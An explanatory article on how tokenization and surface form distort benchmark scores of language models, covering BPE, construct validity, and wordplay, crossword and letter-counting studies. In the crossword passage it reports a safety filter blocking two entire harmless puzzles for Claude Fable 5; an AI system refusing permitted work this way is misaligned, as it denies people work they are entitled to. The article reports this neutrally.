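# How Tokenization and Surface Form Distort Capability Evaluations of Language Models

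## How text becomes tokens, and what a capability test is meant to measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers, researchers and governments judge what the models can do largely by giving them tests, called benchmarks or evaluations, and counting the right answers.

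People write capability tests as text, but a language model works on numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into chunks called tokens, each often a word or part of a word, and looks up a number for each one. Two versions of a question that look alike to a person can therefore reach the model as quite different series of numbers. If the model answers one version correctly and fails the other, a score from either version alone is a poor guide to its ability.

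### Building a vocabulary

A tokenizer cannot give every word its own number, because no list of words is ever complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) addressed this problem for translation software in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Such software typically used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words, but people keep coining names and technical terms, and German writers freely form compounds such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant). Splitting text into single letters would cover every word, but the sequences would be much longer and need more computation. Sennrich and colleagues instead adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method that Gage published in 1994, so that common words stay whole and rare words are split into a few familiar pieces. Most language models now use BPE, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken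 Tokens?* (2025).

*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in a course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, demonstrates the whole procedure on a corpus of five words: *hug* (10 occurrences), *pug* (5), *pun* (12), *bun* (4) and *hugs* (5).

The procedure starts with single characters, here b, g, h, n, p, s and u, and splits every word into them. It then counts each pair of adjacent characters within words. The pair u+g occurs in *hug*, *pug* and *hugs*, which appear 10, 5 and 5 times in the corpus, so its count is 20. The pair p+u occurs 17 times, u+n 16 times and h+u 15 times. Because u+g is the most frequent pair, the procedure adds *ug* to the vocabulary as a new token and writes it as one unit throughout the corpus.

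The algorithm then counts the pairs again. The u in *pug* is now part of *ug*, so p+u drops from 17 to 12, and h+u no longer occurs. The pair u+n, still at 16, is now the most frequent and becomes the token *un*. In the third round, h+ug is the most frequent pair, at 15.

| Round | Pair merged | Count | Corpus after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | h+u+g, p+u+g, p+u+n, b+u+n, h+u+g+s |
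| 1 | u+g | 20 | h+ug, p+ug, p+u+n, b+u+n, h+ug+s |
| 2 | u+n | 16 | h+ug, p+ug, p+un, b+un, h+ug+s |
| 3 | h+ug | 15 | hug, p+ug, p+un, b+un, hug+s |

A fourth round would join p and *un*, which appear together 12 times. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary, so the designer picks a vocabulary size and stops merging at that size. The toy vocabulary has ten entries after three merges. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts real vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

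Once the merges are fixed, the tokenizer can split words that never appeared in the corpus. It cuts a new word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Bug* becomes b+ug. *Unhug* starts as u+n+h+u+g, then becomes u+n+h+ug, un+h+ug, and finally un+hug. The toy tokenizer replaces the m in *mug* with a marker for "unknown" because m was not in its starting set. Tokenizers such as GPT-2's avoid this gap by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so they can represent any character in any script.

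The procedure does not use meaning, syllables or grammar, and its frequency-based splits often differ from grammatical ones. Sometimes they match. In the toy corpus that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch used (*low*, *lowest*, *newer*, *wider*), the unseen word *lower* is split into low+er, much as a linguist would divide it.

### What the model receives

The word "strawberry" became a standard illustration because chatbots often miscounted its r's. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, legoktm (2024) entered the word, without a leading space, into OpenAI's public tokenizer tool with GPT-4's tokenizer selected. The tool split it into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", whose IDs are 496, 675 and 15717.

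In the middle of a sentence, "strawberry" has a space before it, which changes how it is tokenized. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an essay on a discussion forum, lists what GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model with a different tokenizer, receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" The input is eight numbers: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. The seventh stands for "strawberry" and the space before it. Without the space, the same tokenizer splits the word into three tokens. Moving "strawberry" to the start of a line therefore changes the numbers, even though the spelling stays the same.

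BPE tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so the space is part of the token. Willison (2023), a software developer who built a public tool for looking up tokens, gives an example from an OpenAI vocabulary, where "The" with no space is token 464 and "the" with a leading space is token 262. Capitalization also changes the token. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them* shows "red" and "Red", each after a space, with different numbers.

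These numbers are only positions in a list, so consecutive numbers don't indicate related tokens. The model uses each number to look up a vector of hundreds or thousands of values learned in training. As Barolo explains, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy". A vector may also carry some information about spelling if the training text supplied it, but the input itself does not spell the word out. A model given only token 101830 cannot count the r's by looking at the word again, as a person would. It has to rely on what it learned about that token or first write the word out letter by letter.

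Each developer builds its own vocabulary, so different models can split the same text into different tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. Languages also differ in fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

Recent models still work this way. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts for two Claude models in September 2026 with Anthropic's token-counting service. The service returns only totals, so the token boundaries are inferred, but the pattern is regular. A space merges into the next word when it follows a word but not when it follows a number, and "3333 pears" uses one more token than "3333pears". The counts also fit digits being grouped in threes, whereas the open model Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit.

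### One string, many splits

A tokenizer that follows fixed rules always splits a given text the same way, and that split is called the canonical tokenization. The same vocabulary nearly always allows other splits. The ten-entry toy vocabulary contains *hug*, *ug* and all the single letters, so *hugs* can be split as hug+s, h+ug+s or h+u+g+s, all of which decode to the same four letters. The merge rules produce hug+s, so that split is canonical and the other two are non-canonical.

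Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write this down compactly. Let x be a string of characters and t a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, and let decode(t) be the string that results from joining the tokens back together. The set of all valid tokenizations of x is then

T(x) = { t : decode(t) = x }.

The set T(x) has three members for *hugs*. It has six for *unhug*, because *un* can be split in two ways (un, u+n) and *hug* in three (hug, h+ug, h+u+g), and any split of one can combine with any split of the other. Because these options multiply, the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either is a token boundary or is not, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. The maximum for the ten letters of "strawberry" is 512, but the real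 number is lower because most runs of letters are not in the vocabulary.

Ideally, a model would respond in the same way to every member of T(x). Ghosh and Jyothi call this tokenization invariance and write it as f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x), where f is whatever the model computes from its input. This is the ideal because both sequences decode to the same characters, so the same answer is right for both. If the model solves a problem under one tokenization and fails under another, the difficulty of the problem cannot explain the difference.

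A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, but the quantity of interest is often the probability of a text. Zheng and colleagues point out that many researchers have argued for adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in T(x). Standard practice uses only the canonical sequence.

None of this is a reason to expect an actual model to respond the same way to every split. Developers train models almost entirely on canonical splits, so h+u+g+s is an unfamiliar input even though its letters are ordinary. In everyday use, people type text and the tokenizer almost always produces the canonical split, although Ghosh and Jyothi note that other splits arise when developers prune or replace a tokenizer after training. Noncanonical splits are useful in research because an experimenter can keep a question's text identical and vary only how it is divided into tokens.

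Most changes that testers make or overlook are changes in a question's surface form, meaning its spelling, script, spacing, notation and layout, as distinct from the problem it poses. "12 + 7", "twelve plus seven" and "XII + VII" differ in surface form but have the same sum. Changing the surface form changes the string and almost always the tokens. It also changes other things, such as how often the notation appeared in the model's training data. A gap between scores on "12 + 7" and "XII + VII" would therefore show that surface form matters, but not that the tokenizer caused the gap.

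### A score, a skill and the other demands of a question

A score is the number of answers a scoring rule accepted, which a tester uses to learn about a skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the score from the skill with four terms: the phenomenon under study, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that people then make. In its example, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Construct validity is how strongly the score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

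To solve a word problem about the price of apples, a model has to extract the quantities from the text, do the arithmetic, and write the result in a form that the scoring program accepts. Only the arithmetic is mathematics, but a strict program can mark a correct result wrong because of its format, as when the answer key has "1250" and the model writes "1,250 dollars".

A small child may understand what other people believe and still fail a test of it because the instructions were long or the question was oddly worded. Psychologists call such difficulties "task demands", and Hu and Frank (2024) apply the term to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and the ability to interpret and carry out the task.

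Adults can usually guess which demands are hard for children, but that intuition is less reliable for models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that demands which are trivial for people, such as counting, may not be trivial for a language model. Tokenization is a clear case. A literate adult reads the letters of a word without noticeable effort, so a test author may build letter-reading into a question about something else without thinking of it as a demand.

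A confound is something other than the target skill that changes the score, making it a misleading measure of that skill. Whether a given demand is a confound depends on the claim. Suppose a model fails to count the r's in "strawberry". The failure is direct evidence that the model handles spelling badly, if that is the claim, because access to letters is part of what the tester set out to measure. But access to letters is a confound if the claim is that the model cannot count. Messick makes the same point about reading in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a standard work on educational and psychological testing. Heavy reading demands spoil a test of subject knowledge, but not a test that predicts success in a job that requires reading.

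### Errors in both directions

Messick distinguishes "construct-irrelevant difficulty", which makes scores too low, from "construct-irrelevant easiness", which makes them too high. His example of difficulty is a poor reader who knows the subject but fails the written test. Easiness arises when the wording or layout of an item contains a clue, or when the test taker is already familiar with the material, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam gets a piece she has played for years.

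Two invented tests show how this could happen with a language model. In one, a tester wants to measure logical reasoning and writes 100 puzzles about people standing in a queue. To make scoring easy, the tester asks for the name of the last person, spelled backwards. The model identifies the right person in 80 puzzles but misspells the reversed name in 20 of those, so the answer format lowers its score to 60 and understates its reasoning ability.

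In the other test, a tester writes 100 multiple-choice questions about melting points to measure knowledge of metals. The tester copies each correct value from a handbook, often with a decimal place, and makes up round numbers for the wrong values. The model knows the answer to 20 questions. It gets another 40 right by picking the option with the decimal place, and it gets the remaining 40 wrong. It also scores 60, but 40 of those points come from how the options are written, not from knowledge of metals.

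So the same score of 60 could come from a model with 80 per cent of the skill or from one with 20 per cent. Adding more questions doesn't help, because it reduces only the random error. At a true rate of 60 per cent, the random error of a 100-question test (its standard error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 questions it shrinks to about half a point. The distortion from the reversed names or the decimal places stays the same, because every new question has the same flaw. Changing the form of the questions while keeping the underlying problems the same does help.

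People who doubt language models tend to look for clues that inflate scores, while people who think the models are underrated use the same logic to look for task demands that lower them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a model may fail a grammar test because of the task's demands or score highly by using shallow rules of thumb, so neither result alone settles whether it has the competence being tested.

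### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example by assisting with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers choose a level of ability at which they think misuse becomes possible, tie it to a measurable score, and check whether the model reaches it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the typical use, in which a developer argues from the result that the model lacks the capability and therefore needs no safeguards against that misuse. Overestimating a model's ability has very different consequences from underestimating it. If the form of the questions inflates the score, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards or hold back a useful product, and repeated false alarms could make people stop listening. But an alarming score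 usually prompts a closer look, which has a fair chance of finding the mistake. The developer may release a capable model without protection if the form of the questions hides an ability, and a reassuring score gives people little reason to check again. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, examples, tools or further training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safety measures fail, observes that such tests have practical value only if their findings inform decisions about deployment. The failures it lists include both capabilities that stay undetected and accurate warnings that other priorities override.

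## Early cases and tests of wordplay

In June 2020 an independent essayist with early access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, published a long collection of the model's writing. GPT-3 was fluent at parody and satire but much weaker at rhymes, puns, anagrams, acrostics and arithmetic. It had also improved less over its predecessor, GPT-2, on those tasks than on almost anything else.

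The essayist blamed byte-pair encoding. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, and two words that look and sound alike could have no token in common. To learn that they rhyme, the model had to learn that one group of tokens often appeared alongside another, and then do the same for every other pair of sounds. Numbers were split just as irregularly, and "10" could be one token or two. GPT-3's failures fitted this explanation. Its jokes worked when they depended on meaning, but its puns and rhymes often had the right kind of sentence with a word that didn't sound right.

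He then tried changing the format. Putting spaces between the letters of an anagram gives each letter the same token in the scrambled word and in the answer. GPT-3 did better on anagrams with the spaces, although they made the text about three times as long in tokens. It failed at acrostics in ordinary text but succeeded once the prompt set the relevant letters apart, and it got sums right more often when the numbers had commas. No format he tried improved its rhyming.

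Most of these early trials were informal and had no counts. They made tokenization a plausible explanation but could not rule out familiarity, since numbers with commas may also look more like the worked sums in the training text.

### What a success or a failure proves

The same essay says that sampling (drawing answers from a model) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, a maxim that people still use in arguments about evaluation. The essayist had seen several reported failures of GPT-3 disappear. Its developers had published a below-chance score on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts raised the score above 70 per cent. Two critics had collected questions that GPT-3 supposedly could not answer, but they had tested the questions on a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When another researcher gave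 the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

The maxim holds when a right answer is unlikely to come from luck. A program that picks letters at random would correctly reverse a given ten-letter string about once in 141 trillion tries (26¹⁰), so one correct reversal is strong evidence. A correct answer to "Is this sentence a pun?" is weak evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time. The model may also have memorised the answer, or the tester may have drawn a thousand samples and shown only the best. Even a convincing success shows that the model can do the task, but not that it does so reliably.

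Failures are weaker evidence because a capable model can also fail. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. If the model lacks the ability, it always fails. If it has the ability, it always fails on half of all possible prompts and succeeds in 60 per cent of tries on the rest. Ten failures on one prompt lower the probability that the model has the ability only from one half to about one third, because the tester may have chosen a bad prompt. Ten failures on ten independently chosen prompts lower it to about 3 per cent.

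Repeated failures are therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the prompts differ in whatever might be hiding it. Ten rewordings that all present "strawberry" as a single token provide little more evidence than one. The evidence is stronger if the same procedure succeeds with a model known to have the ability. The essayist himself argued from failures when he concluded that GPT-3 could not really rhyme. Many users, some hoping to prove him wrong, had tried many prompts, and he had a mechanism that predicted the result. His conclusion was therefore reasonable for GPT-3, though not for its successors.

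### "Strawberry" and "riedenheit"

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the r's in "strawberry". The forum essay that traced the word to token 101830 in GPT-4o's vocabulary originally claimed that the model could answer only by memorising that this token has three r's. Commenters objected that a model can learn a token's spelling from capitalised versions, typing errors and computer code, then write the word out and count. One of them prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, to put each letter on its own line and keep a running count of the r's. Its final total of 3 was correct, but it put the first count beside the "a". The essay's author agreed that the original claim was too strong and narrowed it to say that the model must rely on something it learned about the token.

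The essay's harder example was "riedenheit", the end of the German word *Zufriedenheit* (contentment). GPT-4o's vocabulary contains this fragment as a single token, and the author reported that ChatGPT could not spell it. One commenter replied that ChatGPT seemed to take the fragment for a misspelling of another word, which would be a misunderstanding rather than an inability to spell. Gemini spelled the fragment easily, but its tokenizer splits it into three tokens. Another commenter got the right letters from ChatGPT on a second attempt, but had put a space before the fragment and no quotation marks around it, which also produced three tokens. The author then found that ChatGPT could spell the single token when asked to do so "letter-by-letter".

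By the maxim, that one success refutes the claim that ChatGPT could not spell the token. ChatGPT failed to reverse it, though, and the author suspected this was because training text contains many spellings but few reversals. A commenter got a correct reversal from GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt that had it spell out longer words containing the fragment, number the letters and then reverse the list. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a different vocabulary from GPT-4o, so it may not have received the fragment as one token. The exchange suggests that models can often spell a token but don't always use that ability when another task requires it.

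The "strawberry" question also became unreliable as a test once it was well known. One participant noticed that Claude had improved on this question but not on similar questions about other words, and guessed that the many online discussions of it had entered the training data. A correct answer of 3 may now reflect the puzzle's popularity more than the ability to count, which is one reason researchers moved to systematic tests with many words.

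Some commenters proposed a "zoom" tool, which a model could call on any word to get its letters back as separate tokens. Models read single-letter tokens easily, so counting r's would become simple. A critic answered that seeing letters on request differs from having learned language from letters, and that the model would have to detect when it needed the tool. He also asked what a model should zoom in on to decide whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem. A supporter replied that tokenization wasn't to blame for this, because letters don't fully record sound. The critic countered that English spelling follows pronunciation closely enough to teach a model a lot.

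The tool is useful to a tester even if the critic is right. If a model fails a question about letters but passes once the tool shows it the letters, the obstacle was access to them. The tool helps much less with a task such as writing verse, where the model has to think of a suitable word among thousands before it has anything to zoom in on.

### One clue, several demands

A British cryptic crossword clue combines several of these difficulties in one line. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), a paper about a crossword-solving system, explains the clue "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". One end of the clue defines the answer and the rest gives instructions for building it, although the whole clue reads like ordinary English about finance. The definition is "capital", meaning a capital city, and the number in brackets is the length of the answer. "Note" stands for MI, from the do-re-mi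 scale, and "aluminium" for its chemical symbol, AL. "Invested in" means that MI goes inside AL, which makes AMIL. In an answer that runs down the grid, "raised" means reversed, which gives LIMA.

Other clues depend on sound. In the invented clue "Cost of a journey, we hear, is just (4)", the cost is a FARE, "we hear" indicates a word that sounds the same, and the answer is FAIR, meaning "just".

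A solver can go wrong at any of these points. ROME fits the definition and length of the first clue but not the wordplay. AMIL has the right letters but lacks the final reversal, and PARIS is a capital but has one letter too many. FARE has the right sound and length for the second clue but is the wrong homophone. A scoring program marks all four as wrong without distinguishing between the errors.

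The total score therefore can't identify the weakness. Suppose each clue makes four demands and a model meets each one 67 per cent of the time, independently. It solves 0.67⁴, or about 20 per cent, of the clues. A second model that always meets three of the demands but handles letters correctly only 20 per cent of the time gets the same score. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to handle one demand at a time for each model and measure how much the score rises.

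### Crossword scores from 2024 to 2026

Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024), in *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?*, tested whether models solved more clues when told which words were the definition. On 1,000 clues from *The Times*, ChatGPT solved 13.4 per cent without this help and 16.2 per cent with it. Two open models, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3, did worse in both conditions. Expert human solvers get about 99 per cent of cryptic clues right. ChatGPT found the definition itself only 41 per cent of the time, but since supplying it added less than three points, most of the difficulty lay elsewhere. ChatGPT's explanations suggest that it struggled with the wordplay. In one, it claimed to get "parmesan" by rearranging the letters of "pan" and adding "to cook cheese".

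In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested stronger models on 2,000 clues from each of several collections. Given five solved examples, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.7 per cent of cryptic clues from *The Guardian* and 41.2 per cent of the plainer clues from *The New York Times*. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the cryptic result, because the model scored 18.5 per cent on *Guardian* clues published after its training data ended. Filling in half the letters of each answer raised its cryptic score to 52.9 per cent.

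In the *Guardian* test, 26.2 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's answers had the wrong number of letters. Some of these were close in meaning to the correct answer, such as LECTURER for PROFESSOR. Saha and colleagues suggest tokenization as a cause and call length errors a major obstacle. Yet when they asked GPT-4 Turbo for the length of a word, it was right for 99.8 per cent of words in a list drawn from model vocabularies. It could evidently count letters but did not always use this ability when choosing an answer. Length errors may also result from choosing the wrong word for other reasons, since a wrong word will often have the wrong length.

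They also read GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning on 100 recent clues from another publisher, Lovatts, with these results:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | 22 |

In this small sample, the score of 65 was misleading in both directions. It included 17 answers that the model reached without a valid derivation, and it left out 13 cases in which the evaluators found no factual or logical error but the answer did not match the key.

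Telling a model the answer's length can also raise its score for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. For *CulturalCrosswords*, Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues (2026) built 53 crosswords from riddles in 42 languages and tested 11 model configurations. On 962 clues with more than one acceptable answer, giving the length raised agreement with the answer key by 22.8 percentage points. When they also gave credit for the other acceptable answers, the gain was only 8.4 points. Much of the apparent improvement came from choosing the expected answer over another valid one.

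Models have since improved on the low scores of 2024. In October 2026 Chatterjee entered Darmok, a system that combines several language models, alongside the human competitors at the *Times* Crossword Championship in London. Darmok solved all 210 clues and finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, against 10 minutes 5 seconds for the human champion. After the event, Chatterjee gave the championship's seven puzzles to single models, three times each. GPT-6 Astra completed all 21 attempts without an error, at a median of about four and a half minutes per puzzle.

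Such models reason at length before answering, which lets them spell words out. Their success shows that tokenization no longer prevents the best models from doing intricate work with letters, though it doesn't mean that they have direct access to the letters in their input.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored lower in the same trial, but neither gave a wrong answer in any puzzle it completed. Claude Fable 5 solved 570 of 630 clues (90.5 per cent), and all 60 missing answers came from two attempts in which a safety filter blocked the whole puzzle. Gemini 4 Argon solved 450. It missed the other 180 in six attempts that ran out of tokens while the model kept rechecking its work. Judging by the totals alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that these models were weaker at wordplay.

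Even when a model makes a real mistake, it may have handled the letters correctly. In June 2026 the two main models in Darmok both answered "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)" with REPOSITED. The correct answer was REDEPOSIT, which uses the same nine letters. Both models lost the point even though they had recognised the anagram and used every letter.

### Puns and rhyme

Puns allow a rough comparison between sound and meaning. Some use one word in two senses, while others use a word that sounds like another, as in "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace". In *A good pun is its own reword*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well eight models could recognise, explain and write both kinds. The models recognised both about equally well. Human annotators checked whether the models' explanations of 100 puns of each kind named the words involved. For the sound-based puns,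 GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the written word 91 per cent of the time but the word it sounds like ("piece" in this example) only 55 per cent of the time. The figures for Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, were 69 and 11 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo's were much closer together, at 96 and 90 per cent.

This is what one would expect if tokens hide sound, but there is another explanation. The sound-alike does not appear in the sentence, so the model has to supply a missing word, which would be harder even with perfect knowledge of pronunciation. Tests with speech offer some support for this second explanation. *Words at Play* (2026) evaluated models that take audio as input and found that some matched human listeners on certain pun tasks but fell well behind on inferring the intended word, even though they had access to the sound. These models differ from text-only models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

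Recognition scores can also be too high. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) trained a small language model on a standard pun collection. It scored 92.5 out of 100 on that collection, using a measure that penalises both missed puns and false alarms, but 64.0 and 65.7 on two other sets whose non-puns were slightly altered puns. The standard collection contains many puns built on stock patterns such as "Old … never die", which a model can learn without understanding the joke. GPT-4o's score with its best prompts fell less, from 93.0 to 86.9 and 83.3. When Zangari and Marcuzzo replaced the key word of a pun with an unrelated one such as "ukulele", models often still called the sentence a pun.

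Errors in rhyming are even harder to trace to tokenization, because spelling only partly records pronunciation. Two words rhyme when they sound the same from the last stressed vowel onwards. "Blue", "shoe" and "through" rhyme despite their different endings, while "cough", "though" and "bough" share their last four letters but don't rhyme. "Read" rhymes with "bead" in the present tense and with "bed" in the past. A model that received every letter separately would still have to learn pronunciation from phonetic dictionaries, poems or the way people misspell words.

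The essayist who tested GPT-3 expected larger models to rhyme only slightly better. Gopher, a Google DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, also failed to rhyme. But chatbots now routinely write rhymed verse while still processing text as tokens, so tokenization made rhyme harder to learn but not impossible. The essayist's own trials had already hinted that rhyming was hard for reasons beyond tokens hiding a word's letters. GPT-3 could produce phonetic spellings for more English words than he had expected, yet it rhymed no better when he included phonetic spellings in the prompt.

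## Letter counting in large benchmarks

Answering a question about the letters in one word requires far less than solving a crossword clue. A short program can also generate thousands of these questions with correct answers, so researchers can look for patterns in the errors. If tokenization obscures the letters in a word, a model's mistakes should depend partly on how the tokenizer splits that word.

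### Four questions about a word

Uzan and Pinter (2026) built *CharBench*, a test about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, balanced by length, from a collection of training text and asked four kinds of question about them.

| Task | Example (answer) | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi" (4) | 89% | 77% |
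| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 66% | 48% |
| Find the first occurrence | "e" in "cheese", counting from 0 (2) | 65% | 44% |
| Find the last occurrence | "n" in "cinnamon", counting from 0 (7) | 63% | 32% |
| All four | | 71% | 50% |

The other six models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. Uzan and Pinter chose them because their tokenizers were public. The prompt told the models to reply with only the final number, so they could not spell the word out first. The scores therefore show what an older generation of models could do without written work. Even under these conditions, counting how often a given letter appears in a word, as in the well-known "strawberry" question, was the easiest of the four tasks.

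### Which words cause errors

Uzan and Pinter scored each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then correlated these scores with properties of the word. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means that accuracy falls as the property rises. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
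|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | |
| Count the different letters | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | |
| Find the first occurrence | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

In both counting tasks, word length and the true count predict errors better than the number of tokens does. For GPT-4o counting a single letter, the correlation is 0.01 with the number of tokens and −0.34 with the true count.

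Guessing, as well as difficulty counting repeated letters, could explain why accuracy falls as the true count rises. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes small Gemma and Qwen models that gave one fixed count, typically "1", to most questions of this kind. A model that always answers "1" is right when a letter occurs once and wrong whenever it repeats, so it would score well on any test in which most letters occur once. This may be why Mistral 7B beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, by 72 to 62 per cent at counting a letter. Mistral's accuracy also had the strongest correlation with the true count of all seven models, at −0.53.

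One remedy is to measure the accuracy that shortcuts alone would achieve. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fits simple predictors that receive only features such as the word's length, its set of letters and the letter in question, and reports accuracy as the margin over the best predictor. For two extra counting tasks, it uses examples chosen so that these shortcuts carry no information about the answer.

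In the locating tasks, by contrast, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. Word length alone does not explain this, even though long tokens occur only in long words. If token length mattered only through word length, its correlation would have to be the weaker of the two, but the correlations for word length were only −0.136 and −0.180. The result is less clear for the weaker models. On average, the position of the first occurrence predicted their errors better than token length did. When asked for the last occurrence, models tended to answer with too high a number, so several did better on letters near the end of a word.

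Locating a letter in a word might depend more on the word's tokens than counting the letter does. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If "strawberry" is split as str+aw+berry, the r's come to 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model could get this right by learning how many r's each token has, without knowing their order. To find the "y", it has to add the lengths of the earlier tokens (3 + 2) and then know that "y" is at position 4 within "berry", which gives position 9, counting from 0. A longer token has more positions that the model could confuse.

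*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) had earlier found that token count was a weak predictor of errors. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues asked eight models to count how often each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the best of them, made a mistake in 17 per cent of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. GPT-4o's errors correlated at 0.50 with the number of repeated letters, 0.44 with word length and 0.19 with the number of tokens. The correlation with how common the word was was close to zero, so unfamiliar words don't seem to be the problem.

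Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization is not the fundamental cause. But their scoring exaggerates the effect of length, because it marks a whole word wrong if the count for any letter is wrong. If a model counts each letter correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right on 92 per cent of words with four different letters but only 82 per cent of words with ten.

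### Separating word length from token count

Long words usually have more tokens than short ones, so a simple correlation cannot tell which of the two matters. Partial correlation is a way to hold one of them fixed. The researcher first uses word length to predict how many tokens each word should have and how often models should succeed on it. Some words have more tokens than their length predicts, and some have a higher success rate than their length predicts. The partial correlation measures whether these two leftovers go together. With T for token count, S for success and L for length, it is

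r(T,S | L) = (r_TS − r_TL × r_LS) / √((1 − r_TL²)(1 − r_LS²)).

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested language models on 2,007 words from the *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee. Players get seven letters and look for words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include one compulsory letter. Tuck and Verma ran 58 puzzles on five sizes of the open model Qwen3, on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on GPT-5-mini, with various limits on output and reasoning, for a total of 39 configurations. For each word, they computed the share of configurations that found it.

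The cleanest comparison uses only the Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer. Token count had almost no correlation with success once length was held fixed (−0.004), while length had a partial correlation of −0.399 with token count held fixed. The published figures imply that, before these adjustments, success had a correlation of about −0.21 with token count and about −0.44 with length. The correlation between length and token count was 0.466. Multiplying −0.44 by 0.466 gives about −0.21, which is the correlation between token count and success one would expect if words with many tokens were harder only because they were longer.

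Tuck and Verma also compared words of the same length. Token count made a significant difference for words of five and six letters, but not for words of four or seven. The models found 27 per cent of five-letter words that were a single token and 22 per cent of those with two tokens. This small gap could also be due to word frequency, because words with a token of their own tend to be common, and common words are easier for models to produce.

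Across all 39 configurations, the partial correlation was −0.110 for token count and −0.446 for length. The token-count figure is harder to interpret because Tuck and Verma took every token count from Qwen3's tokenizer, which may not split words the same way Claude or GPT-5-mini does.

The puzzle also tests whether models can come up with words. No configuration gave a final answer with a forbidden letter, so the models could evidently check letters, but they missed many of the valid words. GPT-5-mini found 68 per cent of them at best and the largest Qwen3 model 23 per cent. Across all configurations, the models missed "data" 94 per cent of the time, although 91 per cent of human players found it. Long words are also often rare, and the analysis did not adjust for rarity, so the length effect may have as much to do with vocabulary as with letters.

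*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about tokens after asking open models how many letters a word has. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for English words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. The paper attributes this decline to tokenization. But a word with six tokens has at least six letters and usually many more, and the paper did not hold length fixed when grouping the words, so the same decline could appear even if tokens had no effect.

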